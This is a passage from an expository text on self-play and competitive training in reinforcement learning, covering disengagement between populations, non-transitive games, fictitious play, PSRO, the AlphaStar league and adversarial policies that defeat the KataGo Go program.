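### Two populations that compete over ones

Hill's defenders were helpless from the start, but two learners can also begin equally strong before one becomes much stronger. Watson and Pollack proposed a very simple game in 2001 that helps show how this happens. Each player is a row of 100 bits, each a zero or a one, and the player with more ones wins.

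Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, ran this game with two populations of 25 players, each starting with 100 zeros. In each generation, every player meets five opponents from the other population and scores 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. The program chooses a parent by comparing two players from the same population and keeping the one with the higher score. It then copies the parent, and each bit has a 0.5% chance of mutating to a randomly drawn value.

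Each population has a *bias*, β, which is the chance that a mutated bit becomes a one. For a player with k ones, mutation changes the number of ones in each generation by an average of

0.005 × (100β − k)

With a bias of 0.5, mutation alone would bring both populations to about 50 ones, because it adds ones to players with fewer and removes them from players with more. When Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge gave both populations this bias, both reached 100. The two sides stayed close, so a player with a single extra one won slightly more often than its neighbours and had more offspring, which was enough to overcome mutation's pull towards 50.

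They then gave one population a bias of 0.75 and the other 0.25. Both climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150. Mutation was then adding an average of an eighth of a one per generation to players on the favoured side and removing as much from players on the other. Soon every player on the favoured side had more ones than any player on the other.

Suppose the favoured players have between 60 and 70 ones and their opponents between 45 and 52. Every favoured player then wins all its games and every opponent loses all of its games, however many ones each has. Scores within each population are therefore identical, so the choice of parents is random and only mutation changes the populations. The favoured side drifted towards 75 ones and the other towards 25, and the gap kept growing, so the two sides could not become evenly matched again by chance.

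Both sides ended up worse off than in the even contest. The winner finished with about 75 ones instead of 100, even though its mutations were more favourable than before. The loser's earlier gains shrank by about half.

The loser declined because mutations in this model mostly removed 1s. A neural network that stops getting useful results may stop improving without getting worse. But the loss of information doesn't depend on mutation, and would affect any learner that relies only on wins and losses.

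Competition between populations does not have to end this way. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) proves that, with suitable settings, two competing populations can solve a simple adversarial problem in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and that a standard evolutionary method without a second population cannot.

### Simulated robots that fell behind

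The wrestling robots that OpenAI cited as evidence for self-play also ran into this problem. In *Emergent complexity via multi-agent competition*, Trapit Bansal and four colleagues describe four games, played by simulated humanoids or by four-legged "ants":

| Game | How to win | What the robots learned |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Two robots start face to face, and each tries to reach the far side first. | Ants blocked their opponents and toppled them with their legs. |
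| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to get past a blocker. | The blocker raised a hand, and the runner eventually ducked under it. |
| Sumo | Each robot tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring. | Humanoids took a stable stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. One stepped aside at the edge as its opponent charged. |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. | The kicker feinted left and right, and the goalkeeper blocked with its arms and legs. |

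A win was generally worth +1,000 and a loss −1,000. The robots also earned rewards for standing and moving, because a robot that can't walk almost never wins by luck. These extra rewards shrank to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training.

To check whether these early rewards produced the skills, Bansal and colleagues trained other robots that kept the rewards throughout. Those robots lost to the ones that ended up competing only to win. In sumo they learned just to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and in the penalty game the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. So the early rewards were needed to start training but held the robots back later.

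In the weakest simulated wind, the sumo humanoid stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, against 179 for a humanoid trained to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The first gust came after 50 steps, so the walkers did not fall over "immediately", contrary to OpenAI's blog post. Sumo had also trained its humanoid to keep its balance when pushed, so the new task was not very different from the old one.

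Bansal and colleagues first trained each robot against the latest version of its opponent. One robot pulled ahead early, and the other never recovered. They illustrate this with two ants in the game Run to Goal. The ants had the same body and the same task, but each learned separately, so one could get ahead without a built-in advantage.

Each robot then played randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, which made training more stable. An older version of a strong opponent is usually weaker, so a robot that has fallen behind can win some games again and learn from how they differ from the games it loses.

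To find out how far back in training to pick opponents from, Bansal and colleagues trained sumo robots with four different ranges of opponents and had the resulting robots play each other. Some of the games were draws.

| Opponents during training | Humanoid: wins | Humanoid: losses | Ant: wins | Ant: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
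| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All versions | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training only against the latest version gave the fewest wins for both bodies, but the best range differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest the ranges differ because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so games against the earliest versions are wasted, whereas an untrained ant is hard to push out of a small ring even if it does nothing sensible.

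### Why sharing a network is not always enough

Chess, shogi and Go are nearly symmetric. Apart from who moves first, both players have the same pieces and the same aim. AlphaZero can therefore represent every position from the point of view of the player to move, and train one network to play both sides.

In a game with different roles, one network may have to learn two different skills. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (Lees and Matiisen, 2026) applies AlphaZero's method to an old Nordic board game in which 16 attackers try to capture a king while 8 defenders try to escort him to a corner. The network has separate outputs for each role, but the roles share most of its layers.

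For the first 75 of 100 rounds of training, each role won roughly 70–80% of its games against past versions of the program. After that, the attacker's win rate rose to 86% and the defender's fell to 52%. By the end, the attacker won about 65% of the games in which the current version played itself. This is far from disengagement, but the roles' win rates had begun to diverge even though the roles shared most of a network. Lees and Matiisen could not tell whether their rules favour the attacker or whether defending is harder to learn.

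The imbalance was worse in a game of tag between simulated humanoids. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained a single network that received its role, pursuer or evader, as an input. Pursuing was far easier than evading. Within several hundred rounds the pursuer was winning consistently, and training collapsed.

Hogg and colleagues dealt with this by changing how often the learner played each role. The learner played evader more often in the next round if the evader had won fewer than half of the latest games, and less often otherwise. This kept the roles closer in strength, although the results come from a single training run. The method also gives the stronger role less practice.

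Another adjustment is to compare each result with the average for the role being played. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains one language model to play both sides of a game, describes a method that does this by keeping a separate average for each role. Suppose that one role wins 80% of its games, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its average result is +0.6 and the other role's is −0.6. If the learner compared every result with the overall average of 0, a win for either role would count as +1. With separate averages, a routine win for the favoured role counts as only +0.4, and a win for the other role as +1.6.

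Separate averages remove a distortion, but they don't make the game any closer, so a very one-sided game still teaches the learner little.

When the two sides have different roles, one doesn't always become much stronger than the other. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), one population of language models set problems for another to solve, and the lead passed back and forth between them.

### Keeping old opponents

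Researchers who evolve competing populations have long used a *hall of fame*, an archive of the best player from each past generation. Current players face these past players as well as their present rivals. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, credits the idea to Rosin and Belew.

The archive of past opponents grows with every generation. Casas reports that Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved predator and prey robots, warned that learners may adapt more and more to past opponents and less to current ones. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAESTRO* that a learner that draws its opponents evenly from all past versions can play many games against opponents that are much too weak for it.

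Training against past versions of the opponent also helps the weaker side much more than the stronger side. It gives the weaker side opponents it can beat, but past versions of the stronger side's rival are usually even weaker than the current one.

In the Tablut experiment, the imbalance between the sides did little harm. Lees and Matiisen had the program play a quarter of its training games against past versions of itself. This raised its final rating, but the attacker still became much stronger than the defender late in training.

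### Holding back the stronger side

Researchers can also stop rewarding the stronger side for winning everything. Handicaps do this by changing the game itself. A method called *reduced virulence* leaves the game alone and changes the score. It takes its name from parasites, which may do better if they don't kill their hosts too quickly. If x is the share of games a player wins, the method gives it a score of

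f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v is a setting between 0.5 and 1. The score is highest when x equals v:

| Share of games won | Score with v = 1 | Score with v = 0.75 | Score with v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

When v is 1, a player's score always rises as it wins more games. Setting v to 0.5 changes the formula to 4x(1 − x), so a player scores highest if it wins exactly half its games and zero if it wins all of them.

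One drawback is that training no longer aims for the strongest possible player. Another is that someone has to choose v, and the right value may change during training. One research group had a person watch the run and adjust v by hand, and later methods adjust it automatically.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared one of those automatic methods with their own. When the gap between the sides grows, their method replaces some of the best players on the stronger side with copies of its worst, and some of the worst players on the weaker side with copies of its best. In the counting game, it kept the sides engaged in all 50 trials for 38 combinations of biases, compared with 12 for the older method. But keeping the contest close was not enough to make the players good, since each method produced a perfect player on the weaker side in every trial for only 18 combinations.

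An earlier attempt failed for a similar reason. Gomes and colleagues describe researchers who rewarded players for producing a wide spread of scores among their opponents, which should have made those players useful tests. But the players that produced the widest spread usually posed little challenge.

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) tries to restore the missing information by scoring each player partly on its results against current opponents and partly on its result against one reference player, which stays fixed until the population has clearly changed. If every current opponent is unbeatable, results against the reference player may still show which of the losing players are better. The reported tests use games such as rock-paper-scissors and simple coordination problems, in which neither side has a large natural advantage, so they provide little evidence of how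 well the method works against disengagement.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

*Prioritised matchmaking* keeps a pool of past opponents but doesn't draw from it evenly. The program records the learner's win rate x against each opponent, converts it into a weight f(x), and picks opponents in proportion to their weights:

probability of picking opponent j = f(xⱼ) / (sum of f over all opponents)

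*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two common weights. The first, x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength. The second, (1 − x) raised to some power, favours opponents that beat the learner.

Suppose the pool has three opponents, which the learner beats 50%, 90% and 99% of the time. With the first rule, their weights are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.0099, which add up to about 0.35, so the program picks the first opponent about 71% of the time (0.25/0.35). With (1 − x)², the weights are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0001.

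| Learner's win rate | Even draw | x(1 − x) | (1 − x)² | 70% even draw, 30% (1 − x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 71% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 26% | 4% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 3% | under 0.1% | 23% |

Both rules avoid the waste of choosing opponents uniformly at random, and with this pool (1 − x)² acts like a stricter version of x(1 − x). They differ much more if the pool also has an opponent that the learner beats only 10% of the time. The x(1 − x) rule picks that opponent about 20% of the time, as often as the one the learner beats 90% of the time, while (1 − x)² picks it about 76% of the time.

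That makes (1 − x)² risky for a learner that has fallen behind. It seeks out the opponents that beat the learner almost every time, and those are the games that teach it least. (This is why AlphaStar's struggling players switched to the other rule.)

Strict rules can also leave the records out of date. With the three opponents in the table, (1 − x)² picks the weakest about once in 2,600 games. If the learner forgot how to beat that opponent, it would take a long time for the record to show it.

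Mixing in some even draws avoids this. The last column of the table uses the mixture from *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025). In his Exploding Kittens experiments, Ananda Kumar made 30% of the draws even.

### Two experiments with drones

Two recent drone experiments reached different conclusions about whether training against earlier versions of an opponent helps. In both, a pursuer and an evader learned separately in simulation before the researchers flew them on real drones.

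Sánchez Roncero and colleagues gave the pursuer ten seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the evader. They compared training against only the latest opponent, against past opponents sampled evenly, and against past opponents sampled with the mixture above. Over three training runs per method, both methods that used past opponents kept the two roles better balanced than training against only the latest one, and the mixture did best.

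In *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the pursuer had to stay close to the evader and keep it in view. The paper compared training against the latest opponent with training against past ones, drawn either evenly or according to how often the learner failed against them. With the same amount of practice for each role, training against the latest opponent gave the best average result for both the pursuer and the evader.

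"Latest opponent" means different things in the two experiments. Tang and colleagues updated both drones at the same time, so each faced an opponent that kept changing. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained one drone at a time against an opponent that stayed fixed for the whole stage, which gives the learner more chance to adapt too closely to it. This might explain why the results disagree, but so might chance, since Tang and colleagues compared only two training runs per method.

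Both experiments rewarded more than winning. Tang and colleagues rewarded the drones at every moment according to distance and visibility, and Sánchez Roncero and colleagues gave the evader a small reward for each moment it survived. An evader that always lost could still learn from lasting longer or staying hidden for more of the game. Partial rewards like these should make disengagement less likely, but a learner may pursue them at the expense of winning, as the sumo robots did.

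Even so, the two sides in Tang and colleagues' experiment became very unequal when each trained against the other's latest version. At the start, the pursuer kept the evader in view 16% of the time. By the end, it managed 91% in one run and 79% in the other. Yet it had become worse at following an evader saved a third of the way through training. Its time with that evader in view fell from 73% to 54% in the first run and from 71% to 43% in the second.

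## When beating the last version is not progress

Like the pursuer drone, a learner can get better against its current opponent while getting worse against older ones. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test for new networks would not detect this. A program learning rock-paper-scissors could pass that test forever without improving, by switching from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

Strength is *transitive* if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, and *non-transitive* if C can still beat A. In a transitive game, a program that beats its last version also beats every earlier version, provided each one beat its predecessor. Elo ratings rely on a similar assumption, because they give each player a single number. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, which would predict even results in games that one side always wins.

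### Answering the last move, or the average of all moves

Suppose the first version of a program always plays rock, and each new version is the best response to the one before. The second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version always beats the one before it, but the third always loses to the first.

In *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1949, each player chooses the best response to everything the other has played so far, as if the opponent picked its next move at random from its past moves. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out exactly what happens in rock-paper-scissors if both players start with rock and settle ties in the same way.

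After the first round, the record contains one rock, so both play paper. They do this three times. Scissors would now have scored 2 against the record (three wins against paper and one loss to rock), while paper would have scored only 1, so both switch to scissors. They play scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times, and so on. Each run is two rounds longer than the last, but the totals draw closer together in proportion:

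| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much a best response can win against it beyond the value of the game under perfect play, which is zero here. After nine rounds, an opponent who always played rock against this mixture would win 5 times in 9 and lose 3, an average gain of 2/9, or about 0.22. The mixture approaches one third of each move, which nobody can exploit.

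When two players learn rock-paper-scissors by fictitious play, the average of each player's past moves improves, but the latest strategy remains as easy to beat as the first. After 90,000 rounds, both players are about to play rock 601 times in a row, and anyone who knew this could win every time with paper. To play the improved average, a player has to keep a record of all its past moves and choose from it at random.

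Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but her proof allows for very slow convergence. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the remaining gap always shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Wang disproved this with a game in which each player has ten moves and the gap shrinks only as fast as one over the cube root.

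In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) built games where fictitious play converges even more slowly. Halving the gap takes about 16 times as many rounds in a game with 20 moves, and about 256 times as many in one with 76 moves. They designed these games to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how long a typical game takes, but they rule out any general guarantee of fast convergence.

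Robinson's theorem also depends on the game being zero-sum. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in 1964 in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

Unlike the procedure in the theorem, AlphaZero plays with its latest network and trains that network against itself rather than against the average of all past versions. Robinson's proof therefore doesn't guarantee that AlphaZero's training will approach perfect play.

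### A game with no best player

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, state the assumption behind self-play directly: if a new version beats the last one, it also beats all the earlier ones. They illustrate how it fails with the *disc game*, in which a player is a point in a disc. A player at (v₁, v₂) facing one at (w₁, w₂) scores

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

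and the opponent scores the negative of that. A player on the rim does best against an opponent a quarter of a turn anticlockwise from it, and draws with one directly opposite.

Suppose the disc has a radius of 1, self-play starts at three o'clock, and each new version is the best response to the last:

| Version | Position | Score against the previous version | Score against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
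| 1 | three o'clock (1, 0) | – | 0 |
| 2 | six o'clock (0, −1) | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | nine o'clock (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | twelve o'clock (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | three o'clock (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

The fifth version is identical to the first, even though the third column looks like steady progress. Smaller steps don't help, because a learner that moves only slightly to beat its current copy still travels around the disc. The only unbeatable player is the point at the centre, which draws every game.

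Every player in the disc game wins against some opponents exactly as much as it loses against others, so no player is strongest. Few games are purely cyclic like this. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. For a real game, we need to know how large the cyclic part is and whether it matters more for weak players or strong ones.

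### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy playing have the shape of a top standing on its point, where height is skill and width is how many different styles beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to be so bad that you lose to almost everyone. The middle is wide because mediocre players can have many different weaknesses. The shape narrows again at the highest skill levels because the best players have few weaknesses left for a particular style to exploit.

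The first result is a proof that the middle can be enormously wide. In Go, two players can each place stones on their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identifying number of about 1,000 bits. Each strategy then looks up its opponent's number in a list to decide whether to win or resign. With suitable lists, any pattern of results is possible, including a cycle of 2^1000 strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Nobody would play like this, so the proof shows that Go contains huge cycles but not that a learner will run into them.

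Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning-top shape in eight small board games, generating about 1,000 players for each. Most were search programs that looked ahead by different amounts, with random choices to vary their play. Some tried to lose, so that the sample would include the weakest players, who form the bottom of the spinning top.

They then played the programs against one another and sorted them into *Nash clusters*. The first cluster contains every player that has a share in the equilibrium mixture for the whole group. The researchers removed those players, found the equilibrium for the rest, and repeated this until none were left. A player that beats all the others forms a cluster alone, whereas rock, paper and scissors belong to the same cluster. A large cluster therefore indicates a lot of non-transitivity at that level.

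The eight games were noughts and crosses, a reverse version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex, two sizes of Go and two sizes of the maze game Quoridor. A ninth set of results came from AlphaStar's StarCraft II players. In all nine, the clusters were largest among players of middling strength and smaller among weaker and stronger players. The disc game and Colonel Blotto did not show this pattern. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as the players got stronger.

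This is weaker evidence about full-sized games than the paper's title suggests. The Go boards were only three and four points wide, and the sample didn't include chess. The choice of programs may also have affected the shape. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge this for StarCraft, where AlphaStar's early players looked as if they were trying to lose because all later ones had trained to beat them.

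The researchers also tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a group of the weakest players in each sample and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a player that beat the group on average. If several players qualified, they chose the weakest, so that the result would not depend on lucky jumps in strength. Small groups cycled in all nine games. Groups above a certain size, which depended on the game, almost always reached the strongest players. No group was large enough in the disc game, while one opponent was enough in an artificial game with purely transitive ratings.

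### Cycles in Chinese chess

In *JiangJun* (2023), Li, Xiong and colleagues looked for the same shape in a full-sized game, xiangqi (Chinese chess). They took more than 10,000 human games from an online platform, grouped the players by Elo rating, and treated each group as a single player. The clusters were again largest in the middle of the rating range.

Using human games avoids the problem of choosing which programs to sample, but it has other problems. If two groups had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the result that the Elo formula predicts, which can only make strength look more transitive. Luck could make strength look less transitive, because groups with similar ratings should have nearly even results, and a small number of games could produce cycles among them by chance.

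They also reported a cycle among three versions of an AlphaZero-style xiangqi program saved during self-play. The first version beat the second with a probability of 0.62, and the second beat the third with a probability of 0.54. For the last link in the cycle, the paper lists a probability of 0.63 that the second version beat the first, which contradicts the first figure. It presumably means that the third version beat the first.

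Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games, luck alone typically shifts the result by about five percentage points, so the middle pair could easily be evenly matched. The program may have gone in a circle, but these results don't show that it did.

### Policy-space response oracles

An archive of old opponents can help a learner that forgets how to beat them, but it leaves open how much weight each should get. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, is a general method for deciding, from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It repeats four steps:

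1. Play the saved policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies, for example its equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Save the new policy and return to the first step.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock and using the equilibrium each time, PSRO runs like this:

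| Saved policies | Equilibrium among them | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| rock | rock | paper |
| rock, paper | paper | scissors |
| rock, paper, scissors | one third of each | nothing does better than draw |

The first two rounds are the same as in plain self-play. In the third, a program trained only against scissors would go back to rock. PSRO still has all three policies, so it finds the mixture and stops.

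Some choices of mixture in the second step turn PSRO into older methods. Putting all the weight on the latest saved policy produces the endless cycle, and weighting every saved policy equally produces a form of fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues preferred mixtures that always give each policy some weight, because a player trained only against the equilibrium may never meet opponents that the equilibrium leaves out, and so may play badly against them.

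PSRO can take a lot of computation. In rock-paper-scissors it had to find every strategy in the game before it could stop, and a larger game may have far too many for that. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared versions of PSRO with self-play in a form of Colonel Blotto where each player divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of 5, 5 and 0 beats 1, 4 and 5, which beats 6, 0 and 4, which beats 5, 5 and 0.

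All three PSRO versions beat self-play when self-play could use only its final player. When it could use every player it had produced during training, it did slightly better than two of the three. In this game, then, self-play had found useful strategies, and much of its weakness came from discarding them.

The version that stayed ahead trained each policy in the equilibrium only against the policies it already beat or drew with. Training each policy on its strengths keeps the policies different from one another. Training them on their weaknesses has the opposite effect. For example, training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors, and doing the same for all three moves makes them more alike.

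Li and colleagues combined PSRO with AlphaZero's tree search in their xiangqi program, JiangJun, which beat their standard AlphaZero program with 85% probability. They then trained a challenger to beat each program. The challengers won 8.41% of the time against JiangJun and 25.53% against the AlphaZero program. But JiangJun was the stronger player anyway, so any challenger would have found it harder to beat. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from avoiding cycles.

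### The AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. An army that is strong against one kind of opponent may be weak against another, so a program trained against its latest copy can easily learn to beat each new copy without getting better overall.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league with twelve learners, four for each of the game's three races. *Main agents* were the players DeepMind wanted to make strong. *Exploiters* existed only to find weaknesses. As *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes it, the types differed mainly in whom they played:

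| Learner | Number | Opponents | Returns to its starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), past players (50%), and main players it could no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions if those were too strong | every time it saves a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | Past players of every type | a quarter of the times it saves a copy |

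Suppose the main agents neglect their defence early in the game. A main exploiter can learn a quick attack that punishes this, even if the attack fails against everyone else. Once the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games (or runs out of time), the league saves a copy of it. The main agents then have to play that copy and learn to stop the attack, while the exploiter starts from scratch and looks for another weakness. League exploiters do the same for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

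The league saved almost 900 players in 44 days. They formed about three million cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one was an exploiter, a player designed to be one-sided. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, because newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

DeepMind also ran smaller experiments on one map, with one race, to test the parts of the league separately. The Elo ratings come from games against a fixed set of test players, on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0. The first experiment compared ways of choosing opponents when the league contained only main agents:

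| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current agent, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

(The last column is an average over the course of training.)

The program trained with plain self-play had an Elo rating almost as high as the one trained with the best method, but there was usually some past version that it beat less than half the time. Its rating barely reflected this because Elo averages over many opponents. Training only against past versions mostly stopped the program from forgetting how to beat them, but slowed learning so much that it ended up far weaker.

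Adding exploiters brought a larger gain:

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column measures how well each league does against the others when all of them use their best mixture of players, so it tests how exploitable the leagues are.

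Human games made a much larger difference than the exploiters. Each learner began by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports what happened without this:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
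| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program was weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. The researchers explain that a program which has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft. It would have to find thousands of correct steps by chance to build aircraft and use them well, and its early losses steer it back to ground units before then. Playing an evenly matched copy that also fights on the ground doesn't correct this. Training on human games introduces the program to other strategies and keeps it practising them.

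AlphaStar is weak evidence that competition can replace human examples. The final version was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but a version trained only by imitation was already rated above 84%. AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so these ratings don't show how it would do against someone who could study it for weaknesses.

### Why AlphaZero needed only its current copy

AlphaZero managed without a league or saved opponents partly because chess, shogi and Go are games of perfect information. A perfect player in these games could announce its whole strategy in advance and still get at least the value of the game, as could the player with the correct moves in the counter game. A rock-paper-scissors player who announced every move in advance would lose every round. Training in these board games can therefore aim at a single unbeatable strategy and doesn't need a mixture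 of opposing styles.

This doesn't prevent imperfect players from beating one another in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero avoided most of these cycles because tree search made it fairly strong from early in training, and there are fewer styles to cover at higher levels of skill. AlphaStar had no search, so on their account it started out weaker, even with the help of human games, and needed a league to cover the wider range of styles at that level.

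A program that simply learns what beats its current copy can come to rely on that copy's recurring mistakes. AlphaZero's search may also help here, because it examines replies that the copy would rarely choose and can reveal that a trap has an easy answer before the network learns to set it.

This explanation is plausible but partly circular. Czarnecki and colleagues assumed that their hypothesis was correct and used the complexity of each program's training method to infer how much of the top it had to cover. AlphaZero's success with one copy is therefore not independent evidence that chess and Go are narrow at the top. The strongest Go players in their sample formed clusters of more than one style, even on a board three points wide.

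The difference between board games and other games is less clear than the explanation implies. Li and colleagues list several strong programs for mahjong and card games that also trained only against their latest version, even though players in these games hide their tiles or cards. OpenAI's later Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against past versions. Hidden information makes cycles more likely, but not every program gets stuck in one. Perfect information doesn't rule out serious weaknesses in the best programs either, since superhuman Go programs can lose to otherwise weak opponents.

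## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A program that beats all its earlier versions can still lose to an opponent that plays nothing like them. Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simulated humanoids trained by self-play, but the humanoids were not very good at their games, so a more skilled program might not have had the weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for the same weakness in KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human.

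### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to do nothing except beat KataGo. They used AlphaZero's method with three changes:

- The opponent in every game was a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn.
- The attacker learned only from the turns on which it moved itself, so that it would not simply imitate KataGo.
- When the attacker's tree search reached a position with KataGo to move, it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply.

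The last change means the attacker needed to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, though it never had access to the network's parameters.

An attacker that starts from random play would learn very little from losing every game to a full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early KataGo network. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later network, and eventually they also gave KataGo more search.

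The first attack the researchers found was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, an area doesn't count as a player's territory while enemy stones stand in it, even if those stones are doomed. The attacker left stray stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass before removing them. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

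They trained again against the repaired version and got a much more serious attack. It also worked on the ordinary version of KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker used only 600 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a later estimate lowered that to 10%. The last two rows come from so few games that the difference between them could be luck, but luck doesn't explain the fall from 97%.

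### How the attack works

Go players capture stones by surrounding them. A group of connected stones needs at least one empty point next to it, called a *liberty*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a connected ring, or *cyclic group*, while closing in on the ring from outside. Each side can now try to capture the other, and KataGo should win because the stones inside the ring have few liberties and no way out. Suppose KataGo needs two moves to capture them and the attacker needs ten to capture the ring. With KataGo to move, it can safely play elsewhere eight times. But KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the entire ring and wins.

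KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur could almost always defend by capturing the stones inside the ring in time.

Search doesn't prevent KataGo's loss, even though the danger is visible on the board, because the search relies on the same network. If the network evaluates the ring as safe with high confidence, the search tends to allocate few visits to moves that would save it.

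In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer David Wu gives part of the reason for the misjudgment. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Some apparent eyes are false. Players use the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule usually works, but it fails when a group loops back on itself to form a ring. Rings are rare in the training games, so the network misjudges rings by applying what it has learned from ordinary groups.

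Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The network's activity was fairly similar up to its 25th layer, but a few units in the 26th differed sharply. When KataGo later trained on ring positions, the same units changed.

### Strength and exploitability

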